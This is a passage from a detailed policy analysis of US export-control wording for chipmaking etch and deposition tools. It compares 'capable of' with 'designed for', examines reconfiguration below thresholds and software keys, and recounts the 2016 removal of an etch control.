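The third exclusion matters most for shared hardware. Suppose a company develops a gas valve for an etcher in 3B001 and later fits the same valve to an ordinary etcher in 3B991, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Once the ordinary etcher is in production, the valve is no longer specially designed. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) confirm that the original reason for developing the part is irrelevant. A faster version of the valve would not qualify for the exclusion, because its performance differs.

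Exclusions 4 to 6 depend on what the developer knew, and the exporter must prove this with documents from the time of development. BIS's examples are contracts, concept designs, marketing plans and declarations in patent applications. Later sales figures do not help. According to the FAQs, a part's first use and main market do not matter under these three exclusions.

Only the first test determines whether a complete machine is specially designed. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which could in principle send a signal to an explosive device. The opener is not specially designed for that purpose because it lacks the necessary range and advanced encoding.

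This test depends more on the machine's properties than on its maker's purpose, so "specially designed" may cover more than "designed for". If the 20:1 etcher can reach 35:1 because of its power supply and valves, officials could argue that it has the relevant properties, whatever its maker intended. The missile regime's definition would exclude the same etcher because it has other uses. A drafter who uses "specially designed" therefore needs to say which definition applies.

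BIS uses "specially designed" for components and accessories in the heading of 3B001, but mostly uses plain "designed" in the etch and deposition paragraphs. According to the FAQs, exporters should apply the definition of "specially designed" only where a paragraph contains that term. In the definition of "space-qualified", BIS uses a note to make "designed" synonymous with "specially designed". That note would be unnecessary if the two terms always meant the same thing.

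### The change of October 2023

When the Bureau of Industry and Security created 3B090 in October 2022, it used "capable of" in many of the deposition paragraphs. The agency replaced the phrase a year later because it had found that "capable of" could cover equipment for mature-node logic chips, as a commenter had warned about tungsten tools. It wanted the controls to depend on a tool's "designed performance". Much else in the tungsten fill paragraph changed at the same time.

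| | October 2022: 3B090.a.2 | October 2023: 3B001.d.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the machine | CVD equipment "capable of" depositing the metal | "Equipment designed for" CVD of the metal |
| Tungsten | Bottom-up fill | Selective bottom-up fill |
| Cobalt | Bottom-up fill | Any fill |
| Largest void or seam | 3 nm or less | No limit |

For tungsten, the new verb and the word "selective" both narrow the control, but removing the limit on voids widens it, because it now covers a tool designed for selective fill even if the tool leaves a 5 nm seam. For cobalt, BIS also dropped the bottom-up requirement, so the control now covers a tool designed to fill holes from the walls inwards.

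Without the 3 nm limit, exporters have less to measure. A 3 nm void is only about eleven tungsten atoms across. To find one, a laboratory has to slice through filled holes and examine them under an electron microscope, and it can examine only a tiny fraction of the billions of contacts on a wafer. Under "capable of", the exporter would have had to decide how many good holes were enough to show that a tool was capable.

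BIS told the commenter that it had put "by performing" in d.2.a, the cobalt paragraph, but the phrase appears only in other paragraphs. BIS also left one instance of "capable of", in the note to paragraph d.6. The paragraph covers ALD equipment "designed for" selective deposition of a barrier or liner, while the note includes equipment "capable of" selective barrier deposition. An exporter could read the note as illustrating the paragraph or as extending it.

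Paragraph 3B001.p.3 covered equipment designed to remove oxide or contamination from a wafer's surface before another process. In the same rule, BIS said the paragraph did not cover an otherwise unlisted deposition tool that could also do this. The paragraph did cover the tool's cleaning chamber if it was exported separately, so the chamber could need a licence on its own even when the whole tool did not.

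### What each verb costs

"Designed for" makes classification depend on the maker's purpose, and the best evidence of that purpose is in the maker's own files. A company that knows the control list could describe a new product as a general tungsten tool while expecting advanced fabs to buy it. Officials can check the hardware for contrary evidence, such as a chamber useful only for selective growth, but some advanced processes differ from older ones only in their recipes.

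The maker's purpose also doesn't limit what a customer does later. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with older-generation lithography tools. BIS defines those tools mainly by numbers, so the wording "designed for" did not cause this problem, but fabs could also use etch and deposition tools beyond their intended purpose.

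In written testimony for a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, McGuire (2025) called for country-wide restrictions on all chipmaking equipment "capable of advanced production". He was describing a policy, not drafting a list entry, but his wording would also cover the many mature-node tools that can contribute to advanced chips, which BIS tried to avoid. McGuire has less reason to avoid this, since he also wants to stop China from dominating mature-node manufacturing.

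"Capable of" is also hard to apply in practice. As with an etcher's "largest" selectivity, nobody can try every recipe, and a customer may find a better one years after the maker classified the model. The phrase also does not specify how reliable the result must be. A tool that fills the holes properly on one wafer in twenty is capable of the process in a laboratory sense but of little use to a fab.

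"Capable of" works better when a formula sets the limit. BIS kept "capability" in its lithography paragraph, which covers scanners with the capability to print features of 45 nm or less, if they also meet an overlay limit. But BIS tells exporters to calculate the feature size with the half-pitch formula, fixing the process factor at 0.25, so nobody has to print a wafer or ask what the maker intended. The best immersion scanners come out at about 36 nm, which is within the limit, while a scanner that uses the same light without water, with a numerical aperture of 0.93, comes out at about 52 nm and is outside it.

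No comparable formula exists for filling a hole with tungsten, so a drafter who wants to use "capable of" has to define the term. The Missile Technology Control Regime bases a rocket's range on the maximum its design allows, ignoring operational restrictions. A note for deposition tools could similarly count any process that a tool can perform with the hardware it ships with, provided that 25 consecutive wafers meet the parameter.

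### How an exporter classifies a tool

The exporter normally makes the first decision by comparing the tool with the list, choosing an ECCN and recording it. For components and accessories, it can use the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *“Specially Designed” Decision Tool*, an online questionnaire. When BIS abolished 3B090 in 2023, it reminded exporters to put the new number on their export clearance documents, even when using a licence issued under the old one.

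An exporter who is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a formal classification. A separate procedure covers parts and accessories that meet the definition of "specially designed" but may not warrant that status. BIS says the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State must all agree before it can release a part from that status. BIS also gives advisory opinions on how to read the rules. In 2023 it suggested that exporters request one if they could not tell whether equipment was for front-end production, the stages in which a fab builds circuits on the wafer.

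The evidence comes from several stages in a tool's life, and each kind answers a different question:

- Specifications list the processes and performance that the maker is prepared to offer. They are easy to obtain but may understate what the tool can do.
- Design records include early concepts, engineering drawings and the results of prototype tests. They are the best evidence of purpose, but a used-equipment dealer or a rival manufacturer seldom has them.
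- Demonstration wafers show what a tool achieved with a particular recipe. Makers often process them on a laboratory machine of the same model, so they may not prove what the machine in the crate can do.
- Acceptance tests show whether a tool meets the figures in the sales contract. Makers often check the vacuum, electronics and wafer handling at the factory, then run the full process only after installing the tool in the customer's fab.

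The most convincing measurement of a result parameter may come after export. Before shipment, the maker is usually the only party with the machine, gases, test wafers and measuring instruments in one place. A customer may see results from a demonstration, but BIS would normally have to rely on the applicant's data.

A customs officer can check much less. They can compare the model and serial numbers with the paperwork, count chambers and perhaps identify a valve from its part number. Even some hardware is hard to see, because a chuck's heating elements are inside it and a large tool may travel in several crates. The officer can't tell by looking at the machine whether it can produce a void-free fill or what its maker designed it to do. In practice, the officer checks that the shipment matches its declared classification, and someone with technical records has to check whether that classification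 is right.

The maker may learn more about what a tool can do after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that equipment exporters typically have staff on site to help operate the machines, and those staff may see a customer run an advanced process on a supposedly ordinary tool. The maker would then have to reconsider the classification of the next shipment if the parameter said "capable of", but if it said "designed for", the maker could keep the old classification unless it began developing the tool for that process.

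### One tungsten tool under both verbs

Suppose a company sells a CVD tool to fabs making 90 nm chips. In the standard recipe, a thin tungsten layer first covers the whole surface, including the barrier on the walls of each hole. The film then thickens from the walls inwards and leaves a seam down the middle. An engineer discovers that, with the same hardware, tungsten grows only on the bare metal at the bottom if the fab omits the barrier and the first layer and lowers the gas pressure. The tungsten then fills a hole 30 nm wide from the bottom up, with no void larger than 2 nm.

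Under the October 2022 wording, the tool needs a licence for China because it can produce this result. So does every identical tool, including those for 90 nm fabs that will never use the new recipe. Under the October 2023 wording, the tool is outside d.2 if the maker's records show that it was designed for ordinary tungsten. The table covers variations on these facts.

| Facts at the time of export | “Capable of” (2022) | “Designed for” (2023) |
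|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried the selective recipe | Covered, though nobody knows it | Not covered |
| The maker has demonstrated the recipe to a customer | Covered | Arguable |
| The maker has added a cleaning chamber for the recipe and advertises selective fill | Covered | Covered |
| A dealer has added such a chamber to a used tool | Covered | Probably covered |

The demonstration is a difficult case because it proves that the maker knew about the selective process but does not prove that the maker designed the machine for it. Officials have a stronger argument if the maker installs the recipe before shipment, because the maker has then prepared that particular tool for selective fill. A recipe locked by software would complicate the decision under both “capable of” and “designed for.”

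The dealer's case depends on whether "designed" includes a later redesign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in its definition of "technology" that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, which suggests that "designed" does include redesign. Writing "designed or modified" would remove the doubt. BIS already uses that phrase for dry etchers, but in 2023 it used only "designed" for deposition tools.

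Even if the tool has an ordinary design history, a neighbouring paragraph might cover it. In 2023 BIS wrote 3B001.d.12 to cover equipment "designed for depositing a metal layer", in a vacuum or inert gas, and "having" selective tungsten growth without a barrier. The maker designed this tool to deposit a metal layer. If a tool "has" selective growth whenever a recipe can produce it, d.12 restores much of the capability test that BIS removed from d.2.

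A drafter could make the result more predictable by using a test that covers both design and marketing, and adding a presumption. BIS does something similar for chips in the eCFR, where it presumes that certain advanced chips are "designed or marketed" for data centres when the company that fabricated or packaged them exports them. The company can rebut the presumption with, for example, a data sheet from an approved chip designer, but the buyer's assurance alone is not enough.

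For the tungsten tool, the paragraph could cover equipment "designed, modified or marketed for" selective bottom-up fill. A note could add that if the maker has demonstrated the process on a model, BIS will presume that the model was designed for it unless the maker proves otherwise with documents from its development. This would leave the untested tool outside the control, but it would also give makers a reason to stop running such demonstrations, or to let customers run them without sharing the results. BIS already forbids exporters to avoid end-use licence requirements by deliberately staying ignorant, and the note would need a similar rule.

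## Setting thresholds for tools that can be reconfigured

A list entry applies to the machine as the maker ships it. A maker can therefore often choose chambers, parts and software that leave a tool just short of a parameter, and sell it without the licence the full version would need. This is lawful, and drafters should expect it. The threshold still works if the buyer loses performance that matters for advanced chips and can't easily restore it.

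### Four ways to get below a parameter

Paragraph 3B001.c.1.c is easy to avoid in this way. It covers equipment designed or modified for anisotropic dry etching that has a pulsed radio-frequency output, a gas valve that switches in less than 300 milliseconds, and an electrostatic chuck (which holds the wafer by electric charge) with at least twenty individually controllable temperature elements, or zones. Each of these three conditions concerns a separate part, so fitting one different part is enough to take a tool out of the paragraph.

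Suppose the maker replaces a 24-zone chuck with a 16-zone one. Etch speed and the width of the lines the etch leaves vary with temperature, and engineers use the zones to correct local errors. On a 300 mm wafer, 24 equal zones would cover about 29 square centimetres each, and 16 zones about 44. The buyer can still correct broad differences, such as those between the centre and the edge, but has less control over small patches and may lose some working chips there. Restoring the performance means replacing the chuck, and probably some of its power supplies and control electronics, then adjusting the recipes. The maker could do this in the customer's fab, but the fab would find it much harder to do alone.

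Slower valves mainly slow production. If a process alternates one second of etching gas with one second of protective gas, each cycle includes two gas changes and takes 2.5 seconds with 250-millisecond valves or 3.2 seconds with 600-millisecond valves. Two hundred cycles then take 640 seconds instead of 500, so the buyer needs 28 per cent more chambers for the same output, but the holes may be just as good. The slowdown is more serious if the gas steps are very short, because switching then takes up most of the cycle. A valve is also smaller and simpler to replace than a chuck.

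Leaving out a component limits the buyer more at first. Paragraph 3B001.d.8, on ALD of the metal that sets a transistor's switching voltage, covers only tools with more than one metal source. A tool shipped with only an aluminium source falls outside the paragraph, but it normally could not make titanium aluminium carbide because it has no supply of titanium. If the maker leaves space and connections for a second source, however, the buyer can add one later and restore the full capability. The buyer can likewise add a missing chamber to a platform with an empty port.

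A software restriction is the easiest change to make and to reverse. A maker could stop a heater from going above a set temperature, or let an engineer control only some of the zones on a chuck. The buyer loses the function until someone changes a setting or enters a key.

The maker can also sell an older model. The buyer then gets none of the newer model's improvements, including some that no parameter covers, and may have no practical way to upgrade. But if both models use the same platform, the buyer may be able to attach a newer chamber later.

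### One etcher in three entries

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a looser version of the same control, 3B993.c.3. It still requires pulsed output, but it covers valve times under 500 milliseconds and requires only ten zones. The table shows how both paragraphs apply to a silicon etcher that starts with pulsed power, 250-millisecond valves and 24 zones.

| Change to the etcher | Meets 3B001.c.1.c? | Meets 3B993.c.3? | Likely entry |
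|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No, because c.3 excludes tools in c.1.c | 3B001 |
| 16 zones | No | Yes | 3B993 |
| 400 ms valves | No | Yes | 3B993 |
| 600 ms valves | No | No | 3B991 |
| 9 zones | No | No | 3B991 |
| No pulsed output | No | No | 3B991 |

In 3B991, the residual entry, the paragraph on single-wafer anisotropic etchers requires computer control and any one of three features:

- a way of detecting the end of the etch other than by the light from the plasma
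- an operating pressure of 26.66 pascals or less
- automatic wafer loading from a cassette through airlocks

Most modern production etchers would have at least one of these.

The results may differ for a tool that etches insulators, because the paragraphs on deep holes, 3B993.c.1 and c.2, have no condition on the chuck. The nine-zone version could fall under c.1 if it can make deep enough holes less than 100 nm wide, and the version with 600-millisecond valves could fall under c.2 if it can make such holes less than 40 nm wide.

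BIS did not explain why it chose 500 milliseconds and ten zones, but these thresholds make it harder to move a silicon etcher to 3B991 by changing its chuck. Before c.3, a maker could move the tool from 3B001 to 3B991 by reducing a 20-zone chuck to 19 zones, which makes each zone only about 5 per cent larger. A small reduction now moves it only to 3B993. To reach 3B991 by changing the chuck, the maker has to go down to nine zones, each more than twice as large as in the 20-zone chuck.

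That still matters to the seller, because 3B993 carries no licence requirement for China as a whole. Whether a 19-zone etcher needs a licence depends on who buys it and, under end-use rules, how they will use it. Many Chinese fabs could therefore buy one without a licence and give up almost nothing.

The difference between 3B993 and 3B991 matters mainly for restricted buyers. In the same rule, BIS created a licence exception that lets certain fabs on its Entity List, a list of restricted foreign organisations, receive older equipment under reporting conditions. Only one organisation was eligible at the time. The exception excludes everything in 3B993, so it could not cover the 16-zone etcher but might cover the one with slow valves.

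The new paragraph leaves a larger gap because it still covers only tools that meet every criterion on its list. An etcher with 600-millisecond valves falls outside c.3 even if its chuck has a hundred zones, and based on the figures above, its buyer may lose only throughput.

BIS doesn't say how to measure switching time either. The text refers to the valve, which may finish moving well before the gas above the wafer has changed. The average time that gas stays in a chamber is roughly

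residence time = pressure × volume ÷ gas flow

At 2.7 pascals, a 30-litre chamber with an inflow of 200 standard cubic centimetres a minute has a residence time of about 0.24 seconds. Clearing 95 per cent of the old gas takes about three times as long. A maker who measured the gas change at the wafer could report a switching time of more than 700 milliseconds for a tool whose valve switches in 250 milliseconds, and argue that neither paragraph covers the tool. A technical note could prevent this by defining switching time as the time from the electrical command to the end of the valve's movement.

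A drafter could also make it harder to leave 3B001 by weakening one part. With pulsed power as a fixed condition, the paragraph could cover either of these combinations:

- at least 20 zones, with valves faster than 500 milliseconds
- at least 10 zones, with valves faster than 300 milliseconds

The 16-zone etcher and the one with 400-millisecond valves would both stay in 3B001. An etcher with both 16 zones and 400-millisecond valves would go to 3B993, and the one with 600-millisecond valves would still not be covered. Covering it would require something like "any two of the following". But some etchers used to make motion sensors also switch gases quickly and use pulsed power, so a two-out-of-three test would probably cover tools used in mature production.

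### Removing conditions on vacuum and atmosphere

In December 2024, BIS removed conditions from three other paragraphs instead of adding a looser tier. The earlier versions of 3B001.d.4, on multistep metal contacts and wiring, and d.12, on selective metal growth, required the transfer chamber or wafer-handling system to maintain an inert environment or a high vacuum of no more than 0.01 pascals, about a ten-millionth of atmospheric pressure. Neither paragraph covered a system that moved wafers at 0.02 pascals without an inert environment, even if it made the same contact as a covered system.

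The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that transfer pressure may vary between systems and that it wanted to identify the tools by their performance. A pressure condition like this is worth removing because a maker may be able to change the pressure without losing anything the buyer needs.

BIS gave a similar reason for removing the atmosphere condition from 3B001.a.4, which covers tools that grow crystalline silicon or silicon germanium. It also said it did not intend its changes to a.4 to alter the original scope, and asked whether the new text covered more or fewer systems. A tool must meet every condition in an "all" list to be covered, so removing a condition can only widen the wording. BIS may therefore have meant that the old wording missed some systems it had always intended to control.

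A tool's configuration still matters under the new text. Paragraph a.4 covers only systems that have at least one chamber for cleaning the wafer and a deposition chamber designed to operate at 685 °C or below, so a maker can leave out the cleaning chamber and sell the rest outside a.4. The buyer could clean wafers in another machine, but silicon forms a thin oxide in air, and growing a good crystal requires a clean surface. Adding a cleaning chamber to the system later would solve that problem.

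Removing the cleaning chamber from the definition would prevent this, but could bring in ordinary equipment for growing silicon layers. Another solution is to follow the paragraph on wafer-handling platforms, 3B001.e, which counts the listed tools that a platform's interfaces "are designed to be connected" to, so an empty port can count. A drafter could write "having, or designed to connect to, a preclean chamber" in a.4. This would cover the incomplete system, but might also cover mature-node platforms whose spare ports fit.

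A control that applies to tools with any one of several features is harder to avoid than one that requires all of them. Paragraph 3B001.d.9 covers rotating ALD tools that have a plasma-enhanced mode, a plasma source, or a shield that confines the plasma. If a maker removes the source but leaves the shield, the tool is still covered. This wording works because each feature indicates the same process. It would not work for the etcher, because pulsed power alone is too common to justify control.

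### Software keys and dormant functions

Many industrial machines need a software key, a code that lets the customer use the machine or some of its functions. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added section 734.19(b) to its regulations to explain when a key needs a licence. A key that gives access to software or hardware, or renews the right to use it, needs the same level of authorisation as the product. A licence for the product also covers its key.

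The licence requirement can change after a tool is delivered. Suppose a fab lawfully buys an etcher without a licence and has to renew its software key every year. If BIS later adds the fab to the Entity List and the etcher now needs a licence, the next key will need one too. A yearly key therefore gives officials some control over a machine already in the fab, which they would not have if the maker had supplied a permanent key at the start.

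In the regulation, BIS classifies a key for hardware under the same ECCN as the hardware, but in the explanation it uses the corresponding software entry. For example, the explanation places a key for hardware in 5A992, an information-security entry, under 5D992.

Under Note 2, section 734.19(b) does not apply to keys that unlock dormant functions, which are functions already in the product that the customer cannot yet use. The note adds that changing or adding features may affect the product's classification. BIS explained that the customer usually has a working product already and wants to buy more features. Some of these features move the product to a higher level of control. BIS's existing policies for such cases vary by product category, and it did not want the note to change them. BIS did not spell out the policy for chipmaking tools.

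Suppose the maker ships the etcher with its 24-zone chuck but uses software to limit the customer to 16 zones. A key that unlocks the other eight is not subject to section 734.19(b), but using it may turn a 3B993 tool into a 3B001 tool. The exporter also has to decide how to classify the locked machine. Paragraph c.1.c requires elements that are "individually controllable", and officials could argue that all 24 qualify if each has its own wiring and only a setting prevents its use. The maker could answer that the customer can control only 16. Classification is easier if the maker wires the 24 elements together in pairs, because the chuck then has 12 controllable elements until someone rewires it.

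The deposition paragraphs are inconsistent in how they treat software limits. Paragraph d.8 requires a precursor vessel "designed and enabled" to operate above 30 °C, so a vessel that software limits to 30 °C arguably does not meet the requirement. Paragraph d.18 requires a precursor source "designed or modified" to operate above 75 °C. A source built for 120 °C but limited by software to 75 °C probably still meets that requirement, because the limit does not change the design.

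The wording in d.18 is safer. For the etcher, a technical note could require exporters to count every temperature element that a key, setting or software update could make individually controllable without replacing or rewiring hardware. Makers would then have to physically remove the capability to avoid the control. However, a maker that builds one chuck for all its customers and locks part of it for those who pay less would need licences for the cheaper tools too.

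### Chambers and parts shipped separately

A part can fall under different export controls depending on whether it ships inside a machine. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that once a controlled memory stack is built into another product, the controls on the larger product apply, and it refers exporters to its general interpretation on parts of machinery. On the same principle, a 24-zone chuck inside an etcher with 600-millisecond valves would ship under the etcher's classification, probably 3B991. If the maker ships the chuck on its own, it has to classify the chuck separately.

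A complete etch chamber with pulsed power, a fast valve and a 24-zone chuck probably meets c.1.c by itself, because it is equipment for anisotropic dry etching. A chamber that performs only one step of a longer process is harder to classify. The hydrogen treatment chamber for a d.4.a tool does not perform all three steps that d.4.a requires, so 3B001 can cover it only as a "specially designed" component or accessory.

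The third exclusion from "specially designed" releases parts shared with a product subject only to anti-terrorism controls. If the etcher with slow valves falls under 3B991, it is such a product, and its 24-zone chuck appears to qualify for release once the etcher is in production. A nine-zone etcher with 250-millisecond valves would release the fast valve in the same way. The maker could then ship the chuck and the valve separately as parts outside 3B001, and a fab could combine them in the machine that c.1.c is meant to control. The 16-zone etcher would not have this effect, because 3B993 also has regional stability controls.

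BIS could dispute this reading, and an end-use rule might still require a licence. But combining an "all" list with this exclusion is risky, because each reduced model can release the parts its maker left unchanged. A drafter can avoid the problem by listing the important part in its own paragraph, for example "electrostatic chucks for 300 mm wafers with twenty or more individually controllable temperature elements". That paragraph would not depend on "specially designed", so the exclusions would not apply, but it would also cover spare chucks for any mature-node etchers that use them.

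In December 2024, the heading of 3B993 mentioned only equipment, so an upgrade part for one of its tools was not automatically in the entry. The heading in Base's *ECCN 3B993*, an unofficial online copy from 2026, also includes "specially designed" components and accessories. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have added those words in January 2025, when it made several clarifications to the December rule. If the copy is accurate, a ten-zone chuck for a c.3 etcher can now be in 3B993 even when it ships alone.

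The American government considers parts a weak point more generally. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking sub-systems. BIS intended to carry out the plan's export control measures by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. None of the main changes in its November 2026 rule concerns sub-systems.

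BIS already controls some lithography upgrades under paragraph 3B993.f.3, which covers commodities designed or modified to make certain controlled scanners more productive. Related entries cover software and technology for the same purpose. A similar paragraph for etchers could cover any kit "designed or modified to bring equipment within 3B001.c". Unlike a list of parts, this wording would cover a kit that contains only ordinary components, though probably not an ordinary valve sold without instructions.

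Once a tool is in a fab, officials depend partly on the maker to notice changes. BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 23, for requests to service, install, upgrade or maintain a tool that a third party has altered since export. It applies if the alteration is for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. The supplier must resolve the concern before going ahead with the work. The words "third party" leave some doubt about whether the red flag covers a tool that the customer altered itself, although the reason for concern is the same.

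The lawyers Payne and Sivakumar write in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that BIS increasingly examines servicing and software support as well as the original export. This scrutiny gives toolmakers a reason to keep records of each tool's configuration, but it has less effect on a fab that can find the parts and reconfigure the tool without the maker's help.

### Evidence from sales to China

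The best-known products redesigned to stay below an American threshold are Nvidia's A800 and H800 processors. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China, and that they had less communication bandwidth than the A100 and H100 but performed nearly as well in AI work.

The public evidence on etch and deposition tools is less direct. Some of it comes from company executives quoted in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report by the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. After the October 2023 rule, Applied Materials' chief financial officer did not expect a further material impact, although the rule covered several of the company's product areas, including metal deposition and ALD. Lam Research also expected no material effect, according to the 2023 report.

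These statements show that the companies expected to keep selling to China, but not which tools they expected to sell. They may have planned to fit different parts, or they may have had enough mature-node customers whose tools had never met the parameters. Lam's managers gave another reason, that earlier restrictions already applied to some of its sales.

The clearest statement about models comes from KLA, an inspection equipment maker, whose chief executive told investors in 2023 that the company had restarted some older product lines and that they remained competitive in China. This is evidence that older models can sell, but KLA had begun to focus on that market several years earlier, so the export controls may not have been the reason for the restart. It is also little help in judging whether an advanced fab would accept an older etcher.

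In other cases, something other than the tool changed. Patel and colleagues report that Lam could not send a certain isotropic etch chamber to China from its American factories but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans took part. The buyer lost no performance. They also report that CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, renamed but did not alter its 17 or 18.5 nm process, calling it 19 nm after BIS changed how it calculated half-pitch. Payne and Sivakumar describe a settlement of about $252 million that Applied Materials reached with the American government over exports linked to China and assembly work abroad, not over a reduced version of a tool.

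We can reasonably infer from these examples that toolmakers also choose configurations with the thresholds in mind. Toolmakers are experienced companies with a great deal of money at stake, and they can see from the list exactly which numbers matter. But none of the examples documents a maker fitting fewer chuck zones or slower valves on tools for China.

Reconfiguration did not preserve every sale to China, but sales totals cannot show how many of the tools still sold there had reduced parts. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026) reports that China supplied $2.89 billion of Lam's revenue, or 35 per cent, in the quarter that ended on 27 September 2026. Lam nevertheless said that licence rules had reduced its sales there. Applied Materials estimated in 2024 that trade rules had shut it out of more than 10 per cent of the Chinese market.

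Comparing orders for the same model inside and outside China, before and after a rule, would give better evidence. If Chinese customers suddenly moved from 24 zones to 19 while others did not, the threshold would be the likely reason. Later orders for larger chucks would show whether they were restoring the lost performance. Makers have these records, and BIS could ask for them when it reviews a threshold.

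Toolmakers have a good answer to the charge that selling such a tool is evasion. A threshold separates tools that need a licence from tools that do not, so it encourages companies to sell the ones below it. Even Patel and colleagues, who want stricter controls, say of the Malaysian sales that "any rational company would do the same". Lam's managers told investors in 2023 that the company followed very strict guidelines, and that customers probably used mature-node tools for advanced chips less often than people feared.

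This answer is convincing when the maker has really removed the capability. A fab that buys a nine-zone etcher gets a less capable machine, which is what the drafter wanted. The answer is much less convincing when the maker ships all 24 zones behind a software lock, or leaves a port empty and offers the missing chamber a year later, because the buyer goes without the performance only until the zones are unlocked or the chamber is installed.

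## Checking the wording against foreign tools and foreign lists

A parameter can describe an American tool accurately and still fail, because a Chinese fab may be able to buy a similar tool from someone else. The American maker then loses a sale without the fab being denied the equipment. Before settling the wording, a drafter has to find out which foreign companies sell tools that meet the parameter, and whether their governments control those tools in similar terms. The Japanese or Dutch government may agree to a matching control on its own suppliers, but no such agreement is possible when the supplier is in China, which is why an earlier American control on etchers ended.

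### The etch control that ended in 2016

The United Kingdom's list of 1994, in the part headed *Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, covered computer-controlled anisotropic plasma etchers that met both of these conditions:

- They loaded wafers automatically from cassettes and had load locks, the airlocks that keep air out of the process chamber.
- They used either magnetic confinement or electron cyclotron resonance (ECR).

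In magnetic confinement, magnets hold the plasma in place and make it denser. In an ECR tool, microwaves drive the plasma's electrons at the frequency at which they naturally circle in a magnetic field:

frequency = electron charge × magnetic field ÷ (2π × electron mass)

At 2.45 gigahertz, the magnetic field has to be about 0.0875 tesla. The electrons then absorb energy so efficiently that the tool can sustain a dense plasma at low pressure. Because the ions collide with less gas, they hit the wafer at a steeper angle and leave straighter walls.

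The British list also covered etchers specially designed for multi-chamber wafer-handling systems, if they used either technique. The next entry applied the same conditions to plasma-enhanced CVD tools. The American text of 2001, in *Category 3* of the Export Administration Regulations, was nearly identical. It listed etchers in 3B001.c and plasma-enhanced CVD tools in 3B001.d. By then, both countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that has agreed on common control lists since 1996.

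In July 2014, SEMI, the trade association for suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, told BIS that comparable etchers were available from China. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), BIS opened an assessment that September, consulted other agencies and exporters, and visited two companies in China. One made etchers that met the parameters of 3B001.c, and the other was a contract chipmaker that used a Chinese etcher. In February 2015 the Under Secretary for Industry and Security determined that a Chinese source could supply China with such etchers in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so the control no longer achieved its purpose.

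SEMI's members stood to gain from this result, but BIS had checked the claim on site. The notice names neither company and gives no production figures, so outsiders cannot tell how BIS decided that the quantity was sufficient.

The United States had committed to controlling everything on the Wassenaar list, so before deleting the paragraph, BIS asked the State Department to propose the deletion to the other members. Meanwhile, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the etchers eligible for a licence exception for civil customers. The members agreed in December 2015, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) removed the paragraph on 20 September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's submission. BIS put new etch controls in the same place in October 2023.

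### Why hardware features age

The governments may have changed the wording between 2001 and 2014, so the finding does not prove that load locks and magnets were poor parameters. But the 2001 text had two weaknesses that any list of hardware features can develop.

Ordinary tools can acquire the features named in a control. Automatic loading and load locks once helped to distinguish production machines from laboratory ones. Because these features save labour and keep the chamber clean, makers began fitting them to all kinds of production etchers, including those for the least demanding chips.

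A new technique can also replace the listed one. During the 1990s toolmakers widely adopted inductively coupled plasma, in which a coil supplies the energy. It produces a dense plasma at low pressure without needing a magnetic field or microwaves. An etcher of this type could outperform an ECR machine and still fall outside the 2001 text.

The residual entry, 3B991, is still written in the old style. The 2001 text already contained its three alternative conditions for single-wafer etchers, which include automatic loading through airlocks. It also contained a similar paragraph on plasma-enhanced CVD tools that ran below 60 pascals or loaded wafers automatically through airlocks. Such common features do little harm in 3B991, which carries few licence requirements, but in 3B001 they would cover both mature and advanced tools.

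Lithography paragraphs in the same lists lasted better because they contained a number that governments could lower. The feature-size threshold for controlling a scanner was 0.7 micrometres in the British list of 1994 and 0.5 micrometres in the American list of 2001. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security lowered it from 95 to 45 nanometres. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the process factor in the formula has also changed. An etch paragraph based only on whether a tool has magnets or load locks has no number to adjust, so governments have to rewrite it.

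The current paragraph on etchers with finely controlled chucks, 3B001.c.1.c, partly shares this problem. BIS can raise the minimum of twenty temperature zones if mature fabs start to buy such chucks as standard. But if a maker finds a way to keep the wafer at a uniform temperature without separate zones, no change to that number will make the paragraph cover the new tool.

### How governments share wording

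The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (September 2024) noted that the relevant multilateral regime had not yet adopted the new controls, which included the two etch paragraphs now subject to a worldwide licence requirement.

Governments have therefore adopted similar controls separately. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. The European Union's 2025 update covered some risks that its member states endorsed but the regimes could not agree on unanimously, according to ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The update added entry 3B501. According to a summary on Mondaq, the entry's paragraphs cover dry etching (k) and deposition (n), among other things.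 The United Kingdom laid parallel regulations before Parliament in November 2025.

An EU member state may require a licence for an item because another member's national list covers it (Lester 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list includes deposition and etching equipment, so Germany, for example, could apply a Dutch etch paragraph to a German exporter without writing its own.

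The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives other governments a reason to match its wording. Its "implemented export controls" licence exception removes the worldwide licence requirement for countries that have adopted "equivalent technical parameters" for the same items. BIS publishes a table of eligible items and countries and revises it as more governments act. For exports that still need a licence, BIS presumes approval for countries in its Group A:1 and denial for those in Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China. It reviews the rest case by case.

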